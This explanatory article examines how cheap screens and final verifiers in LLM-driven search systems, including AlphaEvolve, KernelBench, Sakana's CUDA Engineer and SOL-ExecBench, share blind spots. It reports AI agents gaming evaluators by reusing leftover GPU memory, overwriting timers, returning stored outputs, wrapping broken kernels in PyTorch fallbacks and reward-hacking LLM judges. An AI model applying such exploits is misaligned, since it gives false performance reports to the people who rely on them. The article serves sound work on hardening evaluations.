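# Correlated blind spots between cheap screening scorers and final verifiers

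## How a cheap screen and a final verifier work together

An automated search over programs, prompts or mathematical constructions repeatedly proposes a candidate and scores it. In recent systems, a large language model proposes each candidate by reading some earlier ones with their scores and writing an altered version. Software then runs and scores the new version, and the model works from the better-scoring candidates in the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, call the proposing and scoring parts a generator and an evaluator, and compare the loop to natural selection.

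Scoring a candidate can take a few seconds on one processor, or it can require training a model or running hundreds of benchmark questions. When scoring takes that much compute, searches often do it in stages. A first scorer that needs little compute, the *screen*, runs on every candidate. A strict check that needs much more, the *final verifier*, runs only on the candidates that pass the screen, and its result is the one people report. A sequence in which candidates must pass each check to reach the next is called a *cascade*. Some cascades have three or four stages.

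A cascade screens items first so that the final verifier has fewer to check. The verifier adds safety only to the extent that it catches errors the screen misses, and two checks that have a lot in common may miss the same errors.

### The cascade in AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a typical cascade in *AlphaEvolve*. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer code by the loop above. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then works without further human input. It draws a parent program and a few others from a database of past candidates, puts them into a prompt with their scores, and asks a language model for an edit. It applies the edit, evaluates the new program, and stores promising results in the database.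 The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, proposed many edits, and Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed occasional better ones.

The cascade is an optional part of the evaluation step. A new program first runs at small scale to filter out faulty code. Programs that pass are then tested on sets of test cases of increasing difficulty, each moving to the next set only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. The cascade therefore rejects a weak program after a few runs that use little compute. This can save a lot of compute, because Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on a single candidate.

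Every stage of this cascade, including the last, steers the search, because the scores go back into the database and shape later proposals. A final verifier in the strict sense comes after the search. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results had their own exact checks, and its engineering results also had a final check separate from the search. One task was to speed up the compiled code of FlashAttention, a routine for the central computation in language models. During the search, the system compared each modified version with the original on random inputs. After the search, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, including rare ones on which random testing could have missed an error.

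Another task was to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The search tested candidate rules in a simulator loaded with past workloads. The team then measured the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and again after deployment on the live machines, where it recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. A defect in the simulator could not have inflated the result on the live machines.

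### What the stages cost

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each stage of its search takes. The system, CacheCraft, searches for rules that shrink a language model's cache, the intermediate results the model keeps for every piece of a long prompt. A good rule discards most of the cache while keeping the model's answers almost as accurate. The model that proposes rules takes about 30 seconds to write each candidate. After a syntax check, the screen tries the rule on a 2% sample of RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, which takes 60 to 90 seconds. About 12% of candidates survive and go on to a larger sample, which takes 300 to 450 seconds and supplies three quarters of the score that guides the search. CacheCraft runs the full benchmark only after the search ends.

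At the midpoints of those ranges, evaluating 100 candidates takes about 12,000 seconds with the screen, compared with 37,500 seconds if all 100 go straight to the larger sample.

A search seems to lose little when it scores candidates on only some of the tasks. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied searches over scaffolds, the programs that coordinate a language model's calls and tools. On two question-answering benchmarks, candidates improved little when the search received no scores, but scores from a random subset of the tasks kept their quality close to what full scoring achieved. Extra evaluation of the leading candidates before picking the winner helped a great deal after a search without feedback, and somewhat, though less consistently, after a search with partial feedback.

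So a crude screen can still guide the search. Luo and colleagues' method also reuses observations from the search to pick the winner, which saves money but means that the search and the final choice rest on the same 300 tasks. Their reported scores come from a *held-out check*, a separate set of about 300 tasks whose inputs and results were not used in either stage.

### How a flawed candidate gets through

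A check can err by rejecting a sound candidate, which loses a good idea, or by passing a flawed one, which is a *false acceptance*. Some false acceptances happen by chance, as when a faulty program gives the right answer on the few inputs in the sample. Others are systematic and come from a *blind spot*, a kind of error that the check reliably fails to catch. Georgiev and colleagues mention a problem that requires a function to be positive everywhere, but whose evaluator tests it only at a finite set of points. A function that dips below zero only between those points will pass every time the evaluator runs.

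An *exploit* is a candidate that scores well through a defect of this sort rather than by doing the task. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and found that exploits were a frequent failure. One evolved program defined its own list type and changed what the length of a list meant.

A final verifier is meant to stop such candidates, but it fails when it has the same blind spot as the screen. CacheCraft ran into a *shared blind spot* of this kind. Its rules were supposed to keep only the most important 12% of the cache, but in two runs a mutation deleted five characters from the line that selects those entries, so the rule returned every entry. The model answered very well because its cache was intact. No stage counted the returned entries, so the rule passed the screen, the larger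 sample and the whole benchmark, where both runs scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model with no compression.

Poudel and colleagues found the near-tie suspicious, inspected the entries and repaired the two programs, whose scores then fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The whole benchmark is fifty times the size of the screen's sample, but the extra size did not help catch this error, because every stage measured the quality of the answers without measuring the size of the cache.

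### A worked example

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are flawed. The screen passes 30% of the flawed candidates, and the final verifier on its own would pass 10% of the same 200. Both checks pass all 800 sound candidates. The screen alone would accept 860 candidates, of which 60 (7%) would be flawed.

If the two checks are *conditionally independent*, the pass rates can be multiplied: 10% of 30% is 3%, so 6 flawed candidates pass both. Conditional independence here means that, among flawed candidates, passing one check doesn't change the probability of passing the other. The assumption covers only flawed candidates. Over the whole batch, the checks agree most of the time because both pass the sound candidates, and that agreement does no harm.

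Medical statisticians face the same problem, because doctors often follow one test with another. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe an "AND rule" that counts a patient as ill only if both tests are positive. A healthy patient who tests positive on both corresponds to a flawed candidate that passes both checks. Fanshawe and colleagues call conditional independence a strong assumption. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* goes further, describing the assumption as tenable only if the two tests rest on different biology, for example if one detects visible tissue damage and the other detects genetic material.

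When the assumption fails, one more number describes the damage. Write *a* for the share of flawed candidates that pass the screen, *b* for the share that would pass the final verifier, and *r* for the *error correlation*, which measures how much more often the two checks fail together than independent checks would. Then, for a flawed candidate,

P(both pass) = ab + r·√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

This formula is the definition of a correlation coefficient, rearranged. If a pass counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the covariance of the two checks is the true probability that both pass minus *ab*, the probability if they were independent. *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* writes the covariance in this form for a pair of medical tests. The standard deviations are √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). Dividing the covariance by their product gives *r*, and solving for the true probability that both pass gives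 the formula.

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the square root is about 0.137. An error correlation of 0.3 therefore raises the probability that both stages miss a flawed candidate from 0.03 to 0.071, and about 14 of the 200 flawed candidates get through instead of 6. In the worst case, the screen passes every flawed candidate that the verifier would miss, and all 20 get through.

| How the misses relate | Flawed candidates accepted | All candidates accepted | Share of accepted that are flawed | Verifier's miss rate on the 60 flawed candidates that reach it |
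|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 806 | 0.7% | 10% |
| Error correlation of 0.3 | about 14 | about 814 | 1.7% | 24% |
| Verifier's misses all inside the screen's | 20 | 820 | 2.4% | 33% |

Without a screen, the final verifier would let through the same number, twenty. So in the worst case, the screen saves money but adds no assurance. The verifier misses 10% of flawed candidates in general, but it only receives those that survive the screen, and it may miss a much larger share of those, as the last column shows.

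In the worst case, the error correlation is only about 0.51. Two checks with different miss rates cannot have perfectly correlated errors, and Fanshawe and colleagues point out that the accuracy of each test limits how strongly a pair can correlate. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore nearly the worst possible for this pair, even though it sounds moderate. The correlation can also be negative, when the verifier is unusually good at catching what the screen misses, and then fewer than 6 flawed candidates pass. Longer chains of checks need more terms than this formula has. Estimating *r* takes some care because the verifier in a cascade never runs on the candidates that the screen rejected.

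### Why a search makes it worse

All the shares in the table are small, and 2.4% might be acceptable, but the table assumes a fixed batch of 1,000 candidates. A search produces more candidates like the ones that passed before, so the shares could grow.

In the worst case above, both checks miss the same 20 flawed candidates. If these candidates score well, the search will pick them as parents, and their descendants will tend to have the same flaw. A later batch might again hold 1,000 candidates, 200 of them flawed, but with 100 of the flawed ones in the shared blind spot. The final verifier would then pass 50% of flawed candidates instead of 10%, even though neither check had changed. It would accept 900 candidates, 11% of them flawed.

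Exploits often score well, sometimes absurdly well. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) ran searches on the standard puzzle of packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best legitimate solutions reach about 2.636. Searches with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and no filter for exploits produced best scores above 10 billion. Because the searches drew 70% of their parents from the top-scoring fifth of candidates, the descendants of a single such exploit could come to make up much of the population.

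Ishibashi and colleagues added a second model to inspect each candidate. It flagged 7.8% of candidates in one configuration and 16.6% in another, but none of those generated by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The inspecting model was also GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so a shared blind spot could partly explain why it flagged none. However, unfiltered searches with the weaker model also produced no impossible scores, which suggests that the candidates it generated really contained no gross exploits. The percentages are rough because each configuration had only two runs.

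An exploit can also displace a genuine improvement. In a CacheCraft run of 1,500 rounds, the leading program at round 1,073 was a genuine improvement that scored 90.7 on the larger sample. By round 1,264 the search had again found the exploit involving the missing five characters. The exploit scored 95.6 and became the leader, and the search did not keep the genuine program.

Miss rates measured beforehand on ordinary errors do little to predict which flaws a search will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with an *LLM judge*, a large language model asked to grade an output, as the only source of reward. Training is a different process from a search over programs, but the feedback works in a similar way. Which flaw the trained model exploited first depended on how often it produced that kind of answer at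 the start, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation. Of two related judges, the model learned to exploit the more accurate one (0.979 on ordinary answers) in all three runs and the less accurate one (0.933) in a single run.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flawed answers in the model's earlier training data because the model otherwise produced them too rarely for exploitation to start within a run's 300 training steps. A blind spot does harm only if a candidate reaches it, which is more likely in a long search. Bäuerle and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve runs that last several days and generate many tens of thousands of programs. If one proposal in 10,000 contains a given exploit, the chance of it appearing at least once is about 10% in a batch of 1,000 and over 99% in a run of 50,000. Once a proposal containing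 the exploit scores well, the search selects for it, so the exploit no longer has to recur by chance.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this drift in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* as a general feature of training against imperfect evaluators. Optimisation pushes outputs towards regions where the evaluator is least reliable. They add that a model and an evaluator that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

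The effect of this pressure on the final verifier depends on which scores steer the search. If the search uses only the screen's scores, candidates drift towards any of the screen's blind spots, and they get past the verifier only where it shares those blind spots. If the search also uses the verifier's verdicts, candidates drift towards the shared blind spots specifically. Even a small overlap is then dangerous, because the 6 candidates that slipped through in the independent case could become the parents of the next batch.

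### What the two stages may share

Blind spots usually overlap because of how people built the checks, and four causes are common. The stages may share inputs and machinery, so a candidate that tampers with a timer, a stored answer or a piece of memory corrupts both verdicts. One author, human or machine, may have written the tests for both stages, so any case the author missed is missing from both. The screen and the verifier may be language models from the same family, whose similar training makes them prone to similar mistakes. Or both may derive from the same *specification*, the statement of what a correct candidate must do, so every check that follows it faithfully repeats its omissions.

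## GPU kernels: two checks that shared inputs and memory

Searches for faster GPU kernels offer clear examples of checks that failed together because they shared inputs and memory. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU), where thousands of threads each compute part of the result. Neural networks consist largely of such operations, so a faster kernel saves money every time a model runs. Engineers write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, or use the ready-made ones in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. Kernels seem ideal for automated search because a computer can compare a kernel's output with a trusted program's and then time the kernel.

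### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Many of these searches use KernelBench, a benchmark that Anne Ouyang and colleagues released in early 2025. Its 250 main tasks are 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a good kernel can merge into one, and 50 complete networks. Each task comes with a working PyTorch program, called the reference. The candidate is a kernel that should compute the same thing faster.

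The software that runs the tests, called the harness, checks correctness first. It generates random inputs, runs the reference and the candidate on them, and compares the two outputs number by number, allowing for small rounding differences. If the candidate passes, the harness times it over many runs and averages the times. The reported score is the speedup, which is the reference's time divided by the candidate's.

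In this cascade, one stage checks only the candidate's output and the other measures only its speed, so the score is meaningful only if the candidate does the same work in both. A candidate that is correct during the correctness check and fast during the timing run gets full credit, even if it is never both at once.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented a search system that it had run on all 250 tasks. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models proposed four kernels at a time after seeing up to five earlier correct ones, sorted from slowest to fastest. The median speedup over PyTorch was 1.34x. The announcement, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), claimed speedups as high as 10 to 100x. The project page by Lange, Prasad and colleagues gave even higher figures for single operations, including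 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, whose entries above the diagonal are all zero. In one of the paper's side experiments, the best kernel for that operation reached only about 4.5x.

Users of the social network X soon tested the published kernels. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Another, who posts as main_horse, found a kernel that passed when the reference ran first but failed when the kernel ran first. A correct kernel gives the same answer in either order, so this one had passed only because of something the reference left behind.

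Sakana then admitted that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In the revised paper, Lange, Prasad and colleagues credit main_horse and say the exploit occurred in a small percentage of cases.

Even a small percentage matters, because a kernel that skips most of its work is likely to be the fastest in its batch, and the search then builds on it. The company had also released about 30,000 kernels for others to train on, and automated tests of this kind had labelled 17,481 of them correct.

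### How an unfinished kernel passes

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe a defect of the same kind in KernelBench's own harness. They came across it while training Kevin, a language model that writes kernels, on 180 of the benchmark's tasks. The defect arises from the way software reuses memory. When a program no longer needs a block of GPU memory, PyTorch marks the block as free and keeps it for the next request, because that is quicker than returning it and asking for a new one. PyTorch does not erase the contents. An unfinished kernel could then pass as follows:

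1. The harness runs the reference, which writes the right answer into a block of memory.
2. The harness keeps a copy of the answer for the comparison, and the original block becomes free.
3. The candidate requests memory for an output of the same size. PyTorch supplies the block that has just become free, with the right answer still in it.
4. The candidate computes part of the output, or none of it, and returns the block.
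5. The harness finds the right number in every position and passes the candidate.

The candidate then scores better in the timing run because it skips some of the work. An ordinary bug, such as a loop that stops too early, can produce such a kernel.

More random trials would not catch this exploit, because in each trial the reference runs first and leaves the right answer for the new inputs in memory. Lange, Prasad and colleagues report checking their top kernels on a range of inputs, but that check would also miss the exploit if it ran the reference first.

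Baronio and colleagues repaired the harness by running the candidate before the reference. Any positions that an unfinished kernel doesn't write then hold old data or zeros, and the comparison fails. The repair takes no extra compute, but it only removes answers that the reference would have left in the current trial. If a harness repeats a trial with the same inputs, the candidate's second run can pick up the answer left over from the first trial. The new order is therefore reliable only if each trial has new inputs or the harness wipes the memory between trials.

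Changing the run order also doesn't catch a candidate that gets the right answer by calling PyTorch. In early training runs with smaller models, Baronio and colleagues saw models copy the reference program, or wrap a broken kernel in code that falls back on PyTorch when the kernel fails. The output is correct, but the model has written no working kernel. The team then gave a score of zero to any answer containing certain PyTorch functions or the keywords "try", "except" or "pass", though such a list can miss tricks its writers haven't seen.

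### When the timing run reuses the inputs

A second exploit needs no leftover memory. Suppose the harness creates one set of input objects and uses it for both the correctness check and the timing run. On the first call, the candidate passes the correctness check by doing the full computation, and it stores the result under the input's memory address. In the timing run, the harness calls the candidate repeatedly with the same objects. The candidate returns the stored result each time, so the timer measures a lookup instead of the computation.

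Checking the outputs of the timed runs as well would not expose this candidate, because the stored result is correct for those inputs. The harness has to change the inputs. If it puts new numbers at the old address, the candidate quickly returns an outdated result, which the harness detects only if it checks the timed outputs. If it moves the inputs to a new address, the lookup fails and the candidate has to compute the result.

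*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a kernel benchmark for Nvidia's recent GPUs, takes the second approach. Its harness copies the inputs before every timed run and shifts the address by 256 bytes each time. The copies contain the same numbers, so a candidate could still identify an input by reading a few of its values and return a stored result. To catch this, the team relies on an LLM judge that reads the code before the test.

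The agents in their experiments found other ways to do the computation only when the harness was checking correctness. Some kernels returned a placeholder object that computed its result only when it was compared with another object, which happens in the correctness check but not in the timing run. Another kernel used a CUDA graph, which records a series of GPU operations once and then replays it. The recording pass filled the output with correct results but recorded no operations, so each timed replay did nothing.

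### One set of sizes

KernelBench also tests each task with one fixed set of array sizes. The values in the arrays change between trials, but their distribution stays the same, so some outputs hardly change.

Suppose a task asks for the average squared difference between 500,000 pairs of independent standard normal random numbers. Each squared difference has mean 2 and variance 8, so the average has mean 2 and standard deviation √(8/500,000) = 0.004. A kernel that ignores its inputs and returns 2 will nearly always be within 0.01 of the right answer. If the check tolerates an error of that size, the kernel passes, and it runs faster than any kernel that does the computation.

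Fixed test sizes also reward kernels that work only at those sizes. GPU threads usually work on blocks of a set size, so a kernel needs extra code to handle the remainder when an array does not divide evenly into blocks. If the only test size divides evenly, a kernel can drop that code, run slightly faster and still pass.

In September 2025, much of the Sakana team returned to these problems in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their search on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they removed the tasks they considered contaminated (their lists contain 88), the average fell to 1.49x. If both figures are plain averages over tasks, the search averaged about 5.2x on the removed tasks.

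Some of the removed tasks have outputs that barely vary, including a mean squared error like the one above. The most extreme printed example is a kernel with a speedup of 123.6x. Its task runs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over all channels, and then applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. After the averaging, each list has only one number, so its share is always 1, and the kernel simply uses that value. Its source code still contains the convolution but never uses the result, so a compiler can drop the computation.

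Comparing outputs cannot reject this kernel, because its answer is correct at every size. The fault is in the task, which specifies a large computation that has no effect on the answer. Testing more sizes would reveal the missing remainder code but not this fault, so the only remedy is to drop or rewrite the task.

The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x is not a measure of cheating, since about 60 of the 88 tasks are on the lists only because the reference was inefficient. In one, the reference multiplies by a diagonal matrix stored in full, and a kernel that multiplies each row by the matching diagonal entry was 51 times as fast. That kernel is correct and does run faster, but the speedup mostly reflects how inefficient the reference was. Lange, Sun and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to pick out the inefficient references, and the same model was among those proposing kernels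 in the search.

Their replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, checks correctness across several array sizes, weight initializations and random seeds. The search still measures speed at only one size, and some of the winning kernels were specialized for that size. Kernels for layer normalization and for a small linear layer lost speed at sizes the search had not used, while a kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage.

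### Language models that screen kernels before the hardware test

Lange, Sun and colleagues also screen kernels before the hardware test. In each round, several language models generate eight kernels. Another model then reads each kernel three times with three different prompts, checking for code that will not compile, faulty memory access and wrong numerical results, and approves or rejects the kernel each time. The four kernels with the most approvals are tested on the GPU.

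Reading all eight kernels takes about 1.5 minutes and no GPU. Compiling, checking and timing the four survivors takes about six minutes on four GPUs. With the screen, the valid share of tested kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward passes, the computations that produce a network's output. The screen was especially good at removing kernels that would not compile.

The prompts reached accuracies of 0.82 for compilation, 0.80 for memory and 0.73 for numerical results. Each figure comes from a set of only 30 kernels, half of them correct, so the 95% confidence interval for 0.80 (24 of 30) runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. The figures are probably somewhat high, because an automated procedure had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to do well on these same sets, although the prompts also held up on about 20 new kernels. Accuracy also doesn't reveal the false acceptance rate. On a balanced set,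 an accuracy of 0.73 could mean that the screen accepts 54% of the incorrect kernels and rejects none of the correct ones, or that it misjudges 27% of each.

A screen that reads code could have different blind spots from a test that runs it. The hardware test checks only the outputs for the inputs it tries, and leftover memory can make those outputs misleading. Under the prompt for numerical errors, the model must work out which output positions the threads write and confirm that none is missing. A model that did this correctly would reject the unfinished kernels from February 2025. Conversely, the hardware test will catch a misplaced index that a reader overlooks.

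The design gives up part of this advantage because the screen only ranks kernels and cannot reject them. A kernel with part of its output missing might lose one approval out of three and still rank among the best four. If it then passes the hardware test, the lost approval has no further effect. If all eight proposals are flawed, four of them still go forward.

The evidence for the screen also comes from its agreement with the hardware test. A higher share of valid kernels shows that the screen predicts the hardware verdict well, which saves money. It does not show whether the screen catches kernels that the hardware test wrongly passes, which the screen would need to do to provide extra assurance. If the labels on the 30 kernels in each set also came from hardware tests, tuning the prompts on them would have tuned the screen to repeat the hardware test's mistakes.

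The screen and the final verifier probably share some blind spots. The screen checks a kernel against the same task description, under which the constant softmax is correct. The unused convolution in the source could also make a model that reads it more likely to pass the kernel. The screen also ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the models that proposed kernels.

### What agents tried on SOL-ExecBench

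Lin and colleagues counted how often agents used exploits on SOL-ExecBench, a set of 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. They ran the agents in rounds, and after each round the next agents could build on any solution that had passed. The defences rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | How it works | Submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Computes with less precise numbers than the task requires, then converts the result | 259 (6.4%) |
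| Altered timer | Overwrites the function that measures time | 134 (3.3%) |
| Hidden queue | Sends work to a GPU queue that the timer does not cover | 100 (2.5%) |
| Stored output | Returns results saved during the correctness check | 67 (1.6%) |
| Other | Uses background threads or parallel copies, or skips the work after the first successful check | 29 (0.7%) |

The most common exploit was to use less precise arithmetic, which passed because the comparison tolerates small errors. This exploit didn't involve shared inputs or memory, and the team responded by tightening the tolerance. The other 330 rejected submissions, 56% of the total, worked because the candidate could access the timer, do work the timer didn't measure, or distinguish timed runs from checked ones.

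The harness therefore runs each submission in its own process and produces the reference outputs elsewhere, so the candidate cannot access the reference's discarded memory. It also counts active threads, forbids additional GPU queues, and confirms before and after each run that the timing functions are still the originals. The ban on additional queues excludes some legitimate kernels. The candidate can also still reach the timer, so the team has to anticipate each kind of tampering. The team added defences as the agents found new exploits. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automate this cycle in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*.

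The LLM judge has its own blind spot, since some submissions contained precompiled machine code disguised as a long text string, which a judge cannot review as source code. This disguise does not affect runtime checks, so here the two kinds of check do complement each other. People also review every solution before it becomes a benchmark baseline. The 14.5% figure includes only what the defences caught, and the number of exploits that got past all of them is unknown.

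One further check hardly depends on the harness at all. For each problem, the team calculates the shortest time the hardware could possibly need:

shortest time = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

If a kernel appears to beat this limit, either it has exploited the harness or the limit was miscalculated, so the team investigates. The limit depends on the problem's array sizes and the GPU's specifications, and a candidate cannot tamper with either. However, the check catches only impossible times, so it will often miss an exploit that makes a slow kernel look three times as fast.

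### Testing kernels inside a full framework

Another way to separate the checks is to run the final one in the software where people would use the kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collects 31 tasks from changes developers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. For each task, a model writes a kernel in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. The kernel first goes through the project's own unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of code. The next stage installs the kernel in the full system, runs a complete AI model with it, and measures that model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and its response time. To succeed, a kernel must pass the unit tests, preserve the AI model's accuracy, and be at least 98% as fast as the developers' version.

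Averaged over five model configurations from late 2025 and early 2026, 43.2% of the kernels passed all unit tests but only 18.7% succeeded overall, so more than half of those that passed the unit tests failed in the full system. Only 47.7% of the kernels that passed the unit tests preserved the model's accuracy. That share was 20% for tasks that changed what an existing kernel does, such as adding support for a new number format. Small numerical errors that the unit tests missed lowered the whole model's accuracy.

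With only 31 tasks, these percentages are rough, and some of the failures were correct kernels that were slower than an expert's. But the two stages have different blind spots, because the full system supplies its own inputs, manages its own memory and measures the result that users care about. A kernel that returned a stored answer would make the model's output wrong as soon as the input changed.

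Running a whole model for every candidate would take a lot of compute in a long search, and the test can miss errors that affect only rare inputs, since these may leave the benchmark score unchanged. Huang and colleagues gave the models a task to complete and did not run a long search that selected kernels by their scores in the full system. Their results show how many ordinary mistakes unit tests miss, but not how reliable the framework test would be if its scores guided the search.

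## AlphaEvolve: a fast verifier for the search and an exact one for the theorem

Running a kernel in a full framework is a separate check, but it still tests only some inputs. In mathematics, a final check can sometimes cover every case, as it did when Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*. Their search needed a screen so fast that they had AlphaEvolve write it. Mistakes in that screen could not have made their theorems false, because a slow, exact program checked the few results that the theorems use.

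### What the search was looking for

The theorems concern a colouring problem called MAX-k-CUT. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The task is to give each vertex one of *k* colours so that as many edges as possible are "cut", meaning that their two ends have different colours. Finding the best colouring is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve many problems that nobody yet knows how to solve efficiently.

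Finding a nearly optimal colouring might be easier, and a hardness-of-approximation theorem limits how much easier. For four colours, Nagda and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 0.987 of the best possible cut. This is stronger than the previous result of 0.9883 because a lower figure rules out more algorithms.

For three colours, the proof starts with a list of equations of the form x + y + z = b, where every number is 0, 1 or 2 and the arithmetic wraps around at 3. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to tell a list in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from a list in which only about a third can. The three-colour proof replaces each equation with a *gadget*, a small graph with one vertex for each of the three variables and some helper vertices. The colour of a variable's vertex stands for its value. A good gadget allows a larger cut when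 its equation holds than when it fails. An algorithm that could approximate the best cut of the combined graph closely enough could therefore tell the two kinds of list apart.

The smallest gadget in the paper handles x + y + z = 0 with three colours. It has 18 edges and nine vertices, three for the variables and six helpers. Some colouring of the helpers cuts all 18 edges if the variables add up to 0, but the best colouring cuts only 16 if they don't. AlphaEvolve searched for gadgets with a large gap between these two counts, and scored each gadget by the hardness figure it would yield.

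### Why scoring takes exponential time

To confirm the figure of 16, a program has to show that no colouring does better. The direct way is to try every colouring by brute force. Nine vertices and three colours give 3⁹ = 19,683 colourings, and each extra vertex triples the number. No efficient shortcut is known, because computing the score means solving MAX-k-CUT, the problem the theorem is about.

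For most of the equations, larger gadgets kept giving better results. The final gadgets had up to 14 vertices for three colours and 19 for four, which gives about 4.8 million and 275 billion possible colourings. With a brute-force verifier, the three-colour search already slowed down badly at 11 vertices.

### Evolving the verifier

Nagda and colleagues therefore first used AlphaEvolve to search for a faster verifier, starting from a plain brute-force program. They tested candidates on MAX-k-CUT instances generated from 20 random models, with varying amounts of planted structure. A candidate scored well if it could handle many vertices in an average of one second.

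An incorrect program can be extremely fast, so the search needed protection against exploits. One safeguard compared each candidate's answers with the known answers on the test instances. In the other, a separate LLM judge read the code and decided whether it was correct. Each safeguard alone let incorrect verifiers through, but human inspection showed that the two together were enough.

The two checks plausibly complement each other, since one runs the code on particular inputs and the other reads it. Reading the source can reveal a shortcut that passes every random instance and fails only on unusual graphs, while running the code can catch a misplaced index that a reader overlooks. However, the evidence is a judgment from inspection, not a measured error rate, and it covers only the programs this search produced. The team also inspected the final verifiers by hand, because these might have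 been correct only on the synthetic instances. That worry was reasonable, since the gadgets a search selects are extreme cases and need not resemble random graphs.

The three-colour verifier ran most of its work in an optimized array library, leaving only about 3^(m/3) steps in slow Python for *m* vertices, or roughly 170 at 14 vertices. The four-colour verifier used branch and bound. It coloured one vertex at a time and computed an upper limit on how many edges any completion could cut. If that limit was no higher than the number cut by the best colouring found so far, it abandoned the branch.

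Both were about 10,000 times as fast as brute force, measured at 14 vertices for three colours and 19 for four. With four colours, each extra vertex multiplies the work by four, so a 10,000-fold speedup allows only six or seven more vertices in the same time.

### How an error could be inherited

Brute force can supply the right answers for small test instances but is too slow for large ones. The labels for the large instances came from verifiers that AlphaEvolve had evolved earlier and that had already passed both safeguards.

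Suppose one of these earlier verifiers sets its upper limit slightly too low on graphs with a rare pattern that occurs only in large graphs. On one such graph, it discards the branch containing the best colouring and reports a cut of 40 when the true answer is 41. The verifier agrees with brute force on every small instance and the judge misses the mistake, so the verifier is used to label the large instances, and 40 is recorded as the answer for this graph. A later candidate with the same mistake matches the label, while a correct candidate reports 41 and is marked wrong. The test set would then favour copies of the mistake, which only the judge or a human reader could still find.

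The gadget search could also easily exploit an error of this type. A verifier that overlooks some colourings can err only by reporting too small a cut, and a good gadget should have a small cut when an equation fails. A gadget whose best colourings were all overlooked would therefore score better than it should, and the search would build on it.

A partial remedy that takes little extra compute is to make each verifier return its best colouring along with the number. If two verifiers disagree, a short program can count the edges cut by the colouring with the higher number. If the count matches that number, the lower number was wrong. This exposes an inherited error as soon as any candidate finds a better colouring.

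### The brute-force check

Nagda and colleagues checked the final gadgets with a brute-force program that goes through every constraint, so the theorems do not depend on any of these safeguards. A gadget that had exploited the fast verifier would have wasted search time and then failed this check.

In the earlier formula for two checks, the final verifier's miss rate *b* is zero. Both terms then vanish, so no flawed gadget gets through, however bad the screen is. Search pressure doesn't change this, because the two checks have no shared blind spot for it to push candidates into.

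The exact check takes a moderate amount of time if it runs only at the end. The fast verifier needed about one second for a gadget with 19 vertices, so brute force would need about 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. The four-colour theorem uses four gadgets, one for each value of *b* in the equations, so checking them all might take half a day on one machine. Brute force would have been too slow during the search. The paper's sample starting program has 1,000 seconds to modify a gadget and keep the best version, which is enough time to score about 1,000 versions with the fast verifier but not enough to score one by brute force.

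Sometimes an exact check is fast enough to use throughout. The same paper improves a hardness result for the travelling salesman problem, where one gadget had about 11! (40 million) constraints. A carefully written program checked them in roughly a second, so the search for that gadget needed no evolved verifier.

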